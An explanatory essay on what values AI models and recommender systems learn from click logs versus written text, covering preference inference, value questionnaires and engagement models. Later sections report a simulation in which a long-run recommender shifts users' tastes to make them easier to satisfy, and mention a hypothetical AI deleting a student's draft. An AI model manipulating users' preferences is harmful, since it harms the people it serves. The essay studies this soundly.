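# What values AI models learn from records of behaviour and from written text

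## What are behavioural traces and written text, and how can a model take values from them?

Much of the human-produced data that AI models learn from falls into two kinds. A *behavioural trace* is a record of something a person did without meaning to state a view, such as a click, a like, a purchase or the seconds they spent on a video. *Authored text* is text that someone wrote for a reader, anything from a forum post to a document of principles for an AI model. The systems that pick videos, products and news stories learn mostly from traces, while chatbots learn mostly from text but also from some traces.

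People do many things they wouldn't defend, so a model trained on what they do may learn different values from a model trained on what they write. This is hard to test, partly because the two kinds of data overlap and partly because "a model's values" can mean several different things.

### A row and a paragraph

The Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet logs what its readers see and click. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024), in *EB-NeRD*, released nearly 38 million entries from that log, with a sample value for every field. Strung together, some of the samples make a row like this:

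| User | Articles on screen | Clicked | Time | Seconds on clicked article | Share scrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44038 | 9649538, 9649689, …, 9649569 | 9649689 | 2023-02-25 06:41:40 | 8 | 41% |

Now take a paragraph that a viewer of short videos might write to a friend:

> I want more little science facts in my feed, the sort you repeat at dinner. Instead I get clips of people playing video games, and I can't really blame the app, because I watch them. I watched six last night and felt stupid afterwards.

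The paragraph is invented, but its writer, Alice, is a character from *Compass*, where Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) use her to explain their browser extension for YouTube Shorts. She would like more science facts and fewer game clips, but she keeps watching the game clips.

The row records details that people remember badly, such as the second of the click and which articles the reader passed over. Those other articles matter because a choice can only be interpreted by comparing it with the alternatives. The row doesn't record why the reader clicked or left. Eight seconds and 41 per cent would fit a reader who opened the article by mistake, and equally one who wanted the football score, got it and left. The row also omits articles that the site never showed, and it lacks screen position because Kruse and colleagues shuffled the order of the articles. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020),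 with data from an online shop, includes each item's position (left, centre or right) and the probability that the system would show it there, which helps a researcher tell whether people clicked an item because they liked it or because of where it appeared.

In her paragraph, Alice gives her reason, judges her own conduct, and wishes for something that wasn't on the screen. Her facts are less reliable than the log's. The six clips she mentions may have been eleven, and she is writing for a friend whose opinion she may care about. Paragraphs like hers also come only from people who feel like writing them, whereas everyone who visits a news site leaves a log.

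A lot of data combines behavioural traces with written text. A forum post is written text, but if a developer trains only on posts with many upvotes, the training data also depends on voters' clicks. Chat logs mix the two within a single conversation. Users write their messages deliberately, but mostly to get something done, such as fixing a formula or shortening an email, rather than to tell anyone what matters. The logs also record requests for a second attempt and conversations that users abandoned partway through.

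Ratings of AI answers are harder to classify. A thumbs-up given in passing is close to a like, so it makes sense to count it as a trace. A paid rater who compares two answers against written instructions is closer to filling in a survey, so it makes sense to count that judgement as a stated preference. Even careful ratings are an imperfect measure of what someone likes. According to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), they vary with the wording of the question, the rater's mood and how long ago the rater saw the item.

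People also sometimes use behaviour to send a message. Barua and colleagues note that some viewers rewatch a video on purpose to get more like it. Their extension simulates viewing on its user's behalf so that YouTube's system will learn what the user asked for. In a log, those views would look much like any others.

### How the data gets into a model

A language model is first trained by *next-token prediction*. It processes enormous amounts of text, and at each point training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only 600 social media posts, labelled with the values they express. Before fine-tuning, the model's labels agreed with people's less than people's agreed with one another's;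 afterwards they agreed more.

A *recommender system* ranks items for a user, usually by predicted *engagement*. Engagement means the reactions a platform counts, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. A *reward model* learns from comparisons or reactions to score outputs, and developers then train another model to produce outputs that score well.

The simplest way to train a model on behavioural traces is to have it predict them. *A Large-Scale Rich Context Query and Recommendation Dataset in Online Knowledge-Sharing* (2021), which covers the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, treats each answer a user clicked as a positive example and each answer the site showed but the user didn't click as a negative one. This rule counts unclicked answers as rejected, though the user may just have been in a hurry. A developer can also train a language model on traces by writing out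 a person's past choices as text and fine-tuning the model to predict the next one.

Developers can also use traces to filter authored text by popularity, or to reward a chatbot in later training according to how users reacted to its answers. A model trained only to predict clicks learns what people click, while a model rewarded for clicks is pushed towards whatever gets them. A recommender falls between the two because it is trained to predict, but a site that sorts its page by those predictions is in effect trying to get clicks.

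A model mostly learns from written text by imitating it, and it picks up whatever attitudes the text expresses, including those of villains and of people the writer quotes in order to disagree with them. A developer can also write a statement of principles describing how the model should behave, then train the model on the document itself or on examples and grades based on it. Sentences praising honesty set a standard for every answer when they appear in such a statement, whereas in an ordinary essay they are just one more piece of writing to imitate.

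### What Alice watches, says and stands by

Alice's viewing history suggests that she prefers game clips to science. This is a *revealed preference*, one that an observer infers from what a person chose. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that recommenders rely on revealed preferences whenever they work from past behaviour. If Alice says she wants "science facts" when asked, that is a *stated preference*. An *endorsed preference* is one that she would stand by after reflection.

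It's tempting to treat her answer as the endorsed preference and be done. In the walkthrough by Barua and colleagues, though, her first request turns out to be too narrow. The extension asks whether a video about human culture fits, and she decides that she wants those as well; later she looks over a summary of what it has found for her and adds history. The 15 people in their ten-day trial behaved rather like this. Those whom the extension prompted while they browsed refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative themselves. (Some of those refinements may owe as much to the prompting as to the people.)

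*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines "considered" preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Franklin and colleagues reply, in effect, that any such list of conditions is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people may feel their emotional moments show what they truly want. Nobody can observe what Alice would choose under ideal conditions, so her clicks and survey answers are only evidence of what she would endorse.

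A gap between what people do and what they say they want is easy to produce. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and counted their reactions. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions showed no such preference. The study doesn't establish how common the gap is, because the analysis covers only 20 people and the researchers excluded those without a gap. They excluded only four people for this reason, but the criterion for a gap was easy to meet, since a participant only had to engage with some low-quality news and give it no more than one coin.

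Franklin and colleagues report that recommenders have largely dropped users' stated ratings because ratings were worse at predicting behaviour. Predicting behaviour is an odd test of a stated preference, because Alice would have little need to ask for science facts if her request matched what she already watches.

### What "a model's values" can mean

Saying that a model "values" game clips can mean that it predicts people will choose them, that it calls them good when a user asks, or that its outputs promote them, so that people who follow its suggestions watch more game clips. A *value shift* is a measured change in what a model predicts, states or promotes after training, relative to a named comparison model. A report of a value shift isn't much use unless it specifies which of these changed.

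The same chatbot could correctly predict that Alice will watch another game clip tonight, tell her that she would be happier with a science programme, and then list six games when she asks for ideas for the evening. Training corrects its predictions, statements and suggestions separately. It corrects the predictions using what people do, and may correct the statements using raters' opinions of the wording. What the suggestions promote depends on who follows them.

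The competition that Kruse and colleagues describe shows that a model's accuracy at predicting clicks doesn't determine which kinds of article it recommends. Two models from the winning team were about equally accurate. Given an article that the reader clicked and one that the reader passed over, each ranked the clicked one higher about 88 times in 100. Both then recommended from the same list of 250 new articles. One drew 46 per cent of its recommendations from the *news* category, while the other drew 13 per cent from it and recommended far more sport and entertainment. The organisers ran each model only once, on a fixed list rather than a live page, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

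Research on language models has mostly compared the values they state with the choices they make. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit posts asking for advice, where each option expressed a different value. Across values, the models' questionnaire scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values of the options they picked (1 would be a perfect match, 0 none). For the human participants, the correlation was 0.41. All ten models answered the advice questions almost identically, and their average pattern of choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average. The models and humans may have made similar choices because they share values. A simpler possibility is that the options for some values were better advice, in which case the test measures the quality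 of the options as much as the values of whoever chose them.

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) kept the situations the same and changed only the form of the answer. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its head-to-head comparisons. When the model wrote its own answer, it focused on legal options, safety and regaining control. Across the 17 model set-ups with usable data, ratings still tended to predict choices, and 10 of the set-ups passed every check. The study could not measure whether free writing expresses the same values, because the automatic scoring found values in too few of the answers.

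### Schwartz's scale, and its trouble with models

Most of these studies need a list of values to measure against, and they usually take it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. The 1992 theory had ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, refined them in 2012, and the list now has 19, on a circle where neighbours share a motivation and opposites pull against each other. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* groups them like this:

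| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation; hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence as caring; benevolence as dependability; universalism as concern for all people; universalism towards nature; tolerance |
| Self-enhancement | achievement; power over people (dominance); power through resources; face (public image) |
| Conservation | personal security; societal security; conformity to rules; conformity between people; tradition; humility |

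The questionnaire consists of 57 short portraits of a person, three per value, and respondents rate how much each portrait is like them from 1 to 6. *AI and My Values* (2026) explains that researchers score each value by averaging its three ratings and subtracting the respondent's average over all 57. If Alice averages 5.2 on stimulation and 4.2 overall, her score for stimulation is +1.0. Since every value has three portraits, the 19 scores always sum to zero. The scores therefore measure priorities among the values, and a model's score for power can fall after training just because the model now agrees more strongly with the portraits for other values.

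Personality questionnaires work similarly. People rate self-descriptions, and the ratings add up to scores on traits such as conscientiousness. Both kinds of questionnaire have some power to predict what people do, but the evidence that they predict what models do is poor. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, took real questions from chat logs, advice columns and forums. Each question came with five ready-made answers that an earlier study of 681 people had tied to particular values and traits. They computed how probable each answer was for eight open models. Two versions of the values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaire results and the answer probabilities was only about 0.3 for values, and lower still for personality.

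A likely reason is that it is easy to tell what the items measure. A model trained towards socially approved answers can recognise an item about kindness and give the approved answer. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide what they measured, the models' responses became less consistent. Their alternative is a better proxy for behaviour, but it is still a proxy because it uses five fixed answers rather than free conversation.

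Models' answers also change with small changes in wording. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, therefore gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and treated each model's values as a spread of answers rather than a single point. They define those values as a "latent and stable preference structure", which assumes much of what is in dispute. They found that the models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Huang and colleagues, however, found that the average questionnaire profiles of models and people correlated at 0.91. Both results can be right, because a correlation ignores how extreme the scores are, and the models in Huang's study did give more extreme scores than people. *GYROval* (2026) notes that an earlier team recovered even Schwartz's circle from models' answers only by prompting them in a specific way.

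Researchers can score the values in a model's writing instead of giving it a questionnaire, but readers can disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues gave 1,079 Americans some training and had them label social media posts for all 19 values. The average rank correlation between two people's labels for the same post was 0.20. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for all people in it and no one saw tradition, but they disagreed sharply about whether it expressed humility. The 0.20 correlation probably understates agreement, because most posts express few of the values and one small difference in a rating can change the whole ranking.

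## Why do choices not settle what a person values?

Alice watched six game clips last night. To conclude that she values game clips, an observer has to assume something about how her choices relate to her wants, and no amount of viewing history can confirm that assumption. People also sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen, and an app had already decided which clips Alice could choose from. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

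### One record, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour on its own puts no limit on what a person might value. In their example, a poker player holds a full house and calls instead of folding. She presumably wants the money and thinks her cards will probably win. But she would make the same move if she wanted to flatter an opponent she fancied by losing to him, and his confident play had led her to think he had the stronger hand.

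Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much the person wants each action in each situation. A *planner* is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including intelligence, habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy*, which lists what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to infer the reward function and planner from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the entire policy, even for situations that have never come up, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data.

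The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs Alice's actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Even the claim that Alice cares only about learning Welsh then fits every game clip she has ever watched, because this planner outputs clip-watching for any reward function.

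Three of the possible readings are especially simple:

| Reading | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Exactly what she does: 1 point for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the most points |
| Anti-rational | Anything except what she does: −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the fewest points |
| Indifferent | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Does what she does whatever the points |

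All three readings predict her clicks perfectly, but they differ in what a helpful app should do. On the first reading, it should queue up more game clips; on the second, it should keep them away from her; and on the third, what the app does makes no difference.

Nobody believes the second or third reading, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with contrived ones. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any program that explains Alice into one that produces her behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour. Each reading in the table needs only that program plus a line or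 two of code, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be.

A worse problem arises even if someone finds the right explanation, with Alice's true wants and biases. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts gives another explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as short, but in which Alice wants the opposite of everything she actually wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the right explanation is longer than the silly ones, though they don't prove it. They argue that a believable account of someone's irrationality has to include a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include those differences. It would also have to specify what counts as a bias,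 and people disagree about that and sometimes change their minds. This seems plausible, but not much depends on it, because even if the right explanation were only as short as the silly ones, we still couldn't identify it by choosing the simplest.

How much this matters for training depends on what the model is for. A model that only predicts clicks never has to choose between the readings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) similarly distinguishes inferring preferences to imitate a person, which doesn't require finding the true ones, from inferring them to understand the person, which does. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the pair, compares preferences with scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people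 use, but the choice between preferences does matter because a helper acts on them. If designers sort an app's feed by predicted clicks and believe this gives people what they want, they have adopted the reading in the first row of the table.

People work out one another's aims all the time and often agree about them, so the theorem doesn't show that people's values are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share some beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*, and the theorem implies that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone.

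### The assumption researchers usually make

The most common assumption is that people tend to pick what they want most, with random slips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret everything from demonstrations to someone switching a robot off. In its simplest form, the chance that a person picks option *c* from a set of options *C* is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

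where *r(c)* is how much the person wants the option and β (beta) is how reliably they choose what they want. The denominator just makes the chances add up to one, so the chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, β = 0 gives completely random choice, and as β grows towards infinity the person always picks the best option. Researchers call this *noisy* or *Boltzmann* rationality.

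Suppose Alice, offered one game clip and one science clip, picks the game clip nine times in ten. The formula implies that β multiplied by the difference in reward is about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). If β is 1, she prefers the game clip by 2.2 points, and if β is 2, she prefers it by 1.1. A β of −1 fits her choices equally well, but would mean she prefers the *science* clip by 2.2 points. Researchers rule this out by considering only positive values of β. This is a sensible restriction, but it is a normative assumption, and her choices provide no evidence for it.

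Much chatbot training uses the same formula. A reward model learns the scores that would make raters' choices likely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically fix β at one value for all raters and comparisons. These developers in effect assume that everyone makes random errors and that no question is more misleading than another.

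Random errors are fairly harmless because they average out over many choices, but biases don't average out because they push the same way every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. Students do this because they underestimate how long work takes. An observer using a formula that allows only for random errors can't represent that mistake, so if it happens often enough, the observer will start to infer that the student wants to miss deadlines. Assuming the wrong bias is also misleading. An observer who attributes the behaviour to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that deletes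 the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

One remedy is to estimate β from the data instead of assuming a value for it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tried this on simulated people with known biases. Estimating β was useful but couldn't always capture the biased behaviour, which isn't surprising, since β measures only how noisy someone is. In other simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that biases sometimes made a person's wants easier to infer, if the observer knew which bias the person had. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage than the biases themselves. For example, one simulated agent was too short-sighted to see the farther of two rewards, so it walked to the nearer one. An observer using the formula would conclude that the farther reward couldn't be much better.

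The formula also needs the full set of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess them may get them wrong. When Alice lets the next clip play, she may be choosing it over the other clips in the queue or over going to bed, but a log of what was on her screen covers only the queue. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which mistakes about the options were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

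Even if the formula were exactly right and β were known, choices would leave some questions about a person's values open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the proof for people who make a series of choices and look ahead. Suppose that being in the app gives Alice 5 extra points at every moment, but each action that takes her into the app, or keeps her there, subtracts exactly what the 5 points she is about to get are worth to her in advance. Whatever she does next, the gains and losses cancel out, so she behaves just as she would without them, and no amount of viewing data can reveal whether they exist. But whether Alice enjoys being in the app is one of the first things a developer concerned about her welfare would want to know.

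A similar result holds for people whose patience is inconsistent. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically wait the extra day for the larger sum. Thirty days later, some take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that such a person's choices can leave their wants too ambiguous to infer what they would choose if their patience were consistent. An app would need to infer roughly this to serve the Alice who would like more science facts.

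### When people choose against their own aims

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without really meaning to, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people scrolling through a feed. The platform in the model wants its users to be happy, but it goes wrong by judging what they want from how much they consume, like a host who refills the bowl because the guest ate so many chips.

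Each user has two decision-makers inside. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. *System 2* thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Only when it doesn't appeal does system 2 get to decide whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
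- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time that an item takes.

A session then has two stages. For the first 1/(1 − *q*) items, on average, system 2 wants to be there and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it has had enough, but the user can't leave until system 1 loses interest, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Those items are worth nothing to system 2, and each of them costs it *W*. Adding the two stages together gives

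$$\text{net utility} = \frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p} \qquad\qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Take *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, and vary only the moreishness:

| *p* | Items the user wants | Items after that | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

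Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens sessions from 11 items to 14 but removes three-quarters of the benefit to users, so a platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of approval wrongly concludes that people like the change. Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when *p* reaches five-sixths (about 0.83), where users get no net benefit. Above that value, a visit does the user more harm than good, so system 2 stops opening the app and session length drops to zero.

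The platform could also have reached 14 items by leaving *p* at 0.5 and raising *q* to about 0.92, with clips that hold people's real interest for longer. The user would then want 13 of the 14 items and have a net utility of 5.5 instead of 1. Average session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from that figure which change it has made.

More engagement means more welfare in some conditions. If nothing on the platform is moreish and every item is worth about the same, people stay longer only because they want to. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement remains a good target when these conditions hold approximately. They also prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best for users for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a series of instructional videos where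 one short video would have been enough.

Moreish clips are often also more enjoyable. Suppose that, in the example above, *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to *p*. Net utility then rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5 and falls to 4.2 at *p* = 0.8, while sessions get longer throughout. A platform that chose clips to lengthen sessions would help its users until *p* reached 0.5 and harm them after that.

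The model shows what can happen but does not measure how often it does. It also makes an assumption that favours the platform, that users correctly foresee how a visit will turn out on average. Someone who underestimates *p* would keep opening the app even though visits left them worse off on average. Siding with system 2 is itself a normative assumption. Franklin and colleagues' objection to lists of ideal conditions applies here too, since some people think their impulses are closer to what they truly want.

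For training, the model suggests that some traces deserve more trust than others. System 2 decides whether to open the app and system 1 makes many of the decisions to keep scrolling, so a record of who comes back is better evidence of what people want on reflection than a record of how long they stayed. (Experiments that rush people's choices test a similar idea, and they appear with the evidence on recommender systems.)

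### When the app chooses first

Clicks can mislead even if users have no impulses to fight. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model people who always take the best option available to them. On each visit a site shows two items, and the user picks one of them or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few. If 1 per cent of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them, which makes the average zero. (All these values also vary randomly from item to item.)

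When a page shows two popular items, a user picks one 84 per cent of the time. If the site replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure falls to 76 per cent for users who are not fans of it. If fans are rare enough, the site gets the most clicks by never showing niche items to anyone, so it never finds out who the fans are. Every choice in its log is then of a popular item, and a model trained on the log would learn that people choose popular items.

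Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts each user on one item of each kind and drops the niche item if the user's choices make them seem less likely than before to be a fan. If the site counts only the current visit, the policy lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises average utility by 29.3 per cent. If each visit counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises average utility by 53.4 per cent. Utility can rise by much more than engagement falls because a click counts once towards engagement whether the item was worth 1 or 99 to the user.

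The 53 per cent figure comes from an extreme case in which fans are vanishingly rare and like the niche items correspondingly more, so they get the whole gain while everyone else gets slightly worse pages at the start. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast. When Besbes and colleagues tried other distributions of taste, they found the conflict between clicks and utility only where few enough people liked the niche items. These limits don't change the logical point that a system can't learn from choices it never offered.

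A milder version of the problem arises when a system offers everything, but unevenly. Suppose people like game clips and science clips equally and watch half of whatever they see. A new app shows 60 game clips and 40 science clips on its first day, so it logs 30 views of games and 20 of science. If it divides the next day's feed in proportion to views, it will show 60 and 40 again, and people will appear to prefer games every day. If it gives the leading topic a little extra each day, science clips will eventually disappear. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes the data it learns from. Dividing each topic's views by the number of its clips shown would correct the error here, since both topics come out at one half, but this is possible only if the log includes what the app showed.

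So far the users' tastes have stayed the same. If the app changes those too, a complete record of what it displayed is no longer enough. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and, when people buy the products, naively conclude that they really like them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated something similar in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user has a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and gets more from items that point the same way. Users drift towards tastes that they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie in some parts of the circle also choose more consistently, which makes them easier to please.

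Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the long run. The long-run recommender moved users away from their original tastes and made their tastes more alike. It scored 7.49 against the other's 5.71 when measured by users' tastes at the time, but −0.08 against 1.99 when measured by their original tastes. Its log would look like a success because it would show people choosing what they liked, but a model trained on that log would learn the tastes that the recommender had given them.

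Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they say that nobody had yet measured how large such shifts are on real platforms. The incentive also depends on how the system is trained. A model fitted once to a fixed log can't gain anything by changing the people in it, because their choices have already happened, but it can still learn from preferences that an earlier recommender changed. The short-sighted recommender also shifted users' preferences, though much less, so removing the long-run incentive doesn't remove the effect.

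It isn't obvious which changes are bad, either. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, observe that when a recommender's predictions improve, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit it. Some changes are also welcome. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a feed that brought this about would help that person. Carroll and colleagues compare the shifts with what would happen if the app showed items at random, but that comparison doesn't distinguish changes people hope for from changes they resent. Ashton and Franklin say that to separate them, a system has to learn what people want their preferences to be, which a click log doesn't record directly.

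### What can narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing, but real observers can assume quite a lot. Shah and colleagues looked for a small set of assumptions that would avoid its conclusion. They assumed that a person approaches similar tasks in the same way, and then added either that the person is reasonably good at the tasks or that the observer already knows what the person wanted in some of them.

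In the second version, an observer would learn Alice's biases from evenings when she opens the app to find a particular video and says so. By watching how often a game clip sidetracks her, the observer could estimate how distractible she is and allow for it on other evenings. The weakness is that this assumes she behaves the same way on both kinds of evening, and Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Their results were mixed. Learning a simulated person's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the inaccuracies of the neural network they used to model the person's planning outweighed the benefit, which is more a problem with the tools of 2019 than with the idea.

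Psychology can supply some of the missing assumptions. If researchers know that people underestimate how long work takes, they can build this into the model and avoid concluding that students enjoy missing deadlines. Skalse and Abate expect such additions to reduce the errors but never eliminate them, except possibly in very narrow domains. So it matters whether a slightly wrong account of how people choose leads to small or large errors in the inferred values, and most of their paper examines when each happens.

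Other kinds of data can help too, though each helps with a different problem. In the poker example, anyone who could see how the player estimated her chances, from the cards or her opponent's manner, could tell what she wanted. Doing the same with a human brain would require knowing what its signals represent. Showing some items at random deals with uneven exposure, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest short surveys to find out whether longer sessions leave people more or less satisfied. Random display doesn't correct for impulse, however. If an app showed Alice random clips for a month, it would still be recording what she watches without thinking.

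## Is what people say they value a better standard than what they do?

Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot on clicks, and it starts suggesting more game clips and fewer science clips to Alice. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether the suggestions should match what Alice watches, what she says she wants, or what she would stand by after thinking it over. Some philosophers think preferences of any kind are the wrong standard. What Alice says is often better evidence of what she would stand by than her clicks are, but people sometimes say things to look good, and sometimes they have no settled view until someone asks.

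### Judging by choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he wanted to avoid any reference to mental states. Economists had no good way to measure utility, but anyone can observe what people buy. Others later worked out how to turn a finite list of consistent choices into a numerical scale that predicts new ones.

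Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes three things called revealed preference theory: a set of methods, the claim that economists should use only choices as evidence, and the claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. None of them implies that people are better off when they get what they choose. A developer who treats clicks as the standard for what is good for users must also assume this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend that assumption for every preference.

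Johanna Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) defends the third claim. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and psychologists disagree about the details. If preferences are just patterns of choice, economists can ignore how people make decisions and apply the same theory to anyone who chooses consistently, including rats and pigeons. In one of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next, to stay calm for an important meeting. To make these choices consistent, an economist has to describe the options as coffee on an ordinary morning and tea before a meeting. Hardly anyone has such a detailed preference in mind, so Thoma treats it as a summary of behaviour. An observer can use the pattern to infer the person's simpler desires for a pleasant taste and for calm.

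A common objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck, who rejects Thoma's view, discusses Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must take the chooser's beliefs into account when they describe the options. On that description, Sam chose avocado cream. This may save the definition, but it creates a problem for anyone working from click logs. The logs record which video Alice opened, but not what a misleading thumbnail may have led her to expect.

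Beck replies that economists can ignore the psychological details and still treat preferences as mental states, defined by the role they play in producing choices. They could then explain why Alice watched a clip by saying that she preferred it, which would explain nothing if preferring the clip just meant choosing it.

Choices can be a poor standard even when nobody is mistaken about the options. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move it up one setting, which hurts negligibly more, and receive $10,000. He can never move it back. Each step seems worth taking, but he may end up in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. He chooses 1 over 0, 2 over 1 and so on, but at the top he would choose 0, and no consistent ranking fits all these choices. Similarly, Alice's next clip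 takes only half a minute, and a long series of choices to watch one more doesn't settle whether she prefers an evening of clips to an evening without them.

### Why people distrust talk

The most familiar argument for judging values by choices is that people can easily say they value something without acting on it. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines someone who often says they love classical music but played 847 hours of Taylor Swift on Spotify in a year. People also say they would pay more for healthy food, then order the cheap burger.

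Researchers call one cause of this *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. An anonymous survey removes the audience, but people may still want to think well of themselves. The problem should be worst where everyone knows which answer is respectable. There is some reason to doubt Alice when she says she wants science facts, because that answer makes her look good, but much less when she says she wants shorter answers from a chatbot. Studies that judge a real feed by what its users say they want have this weakness too.

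An answer that flatters the speaker can still be informative. Someone who says they love classical music may put on Taylor Swift while cooking and sincerely wish they spent more time listening to Bach. Their answer would then describe their habits poorly but still be a fair description of their ideal.

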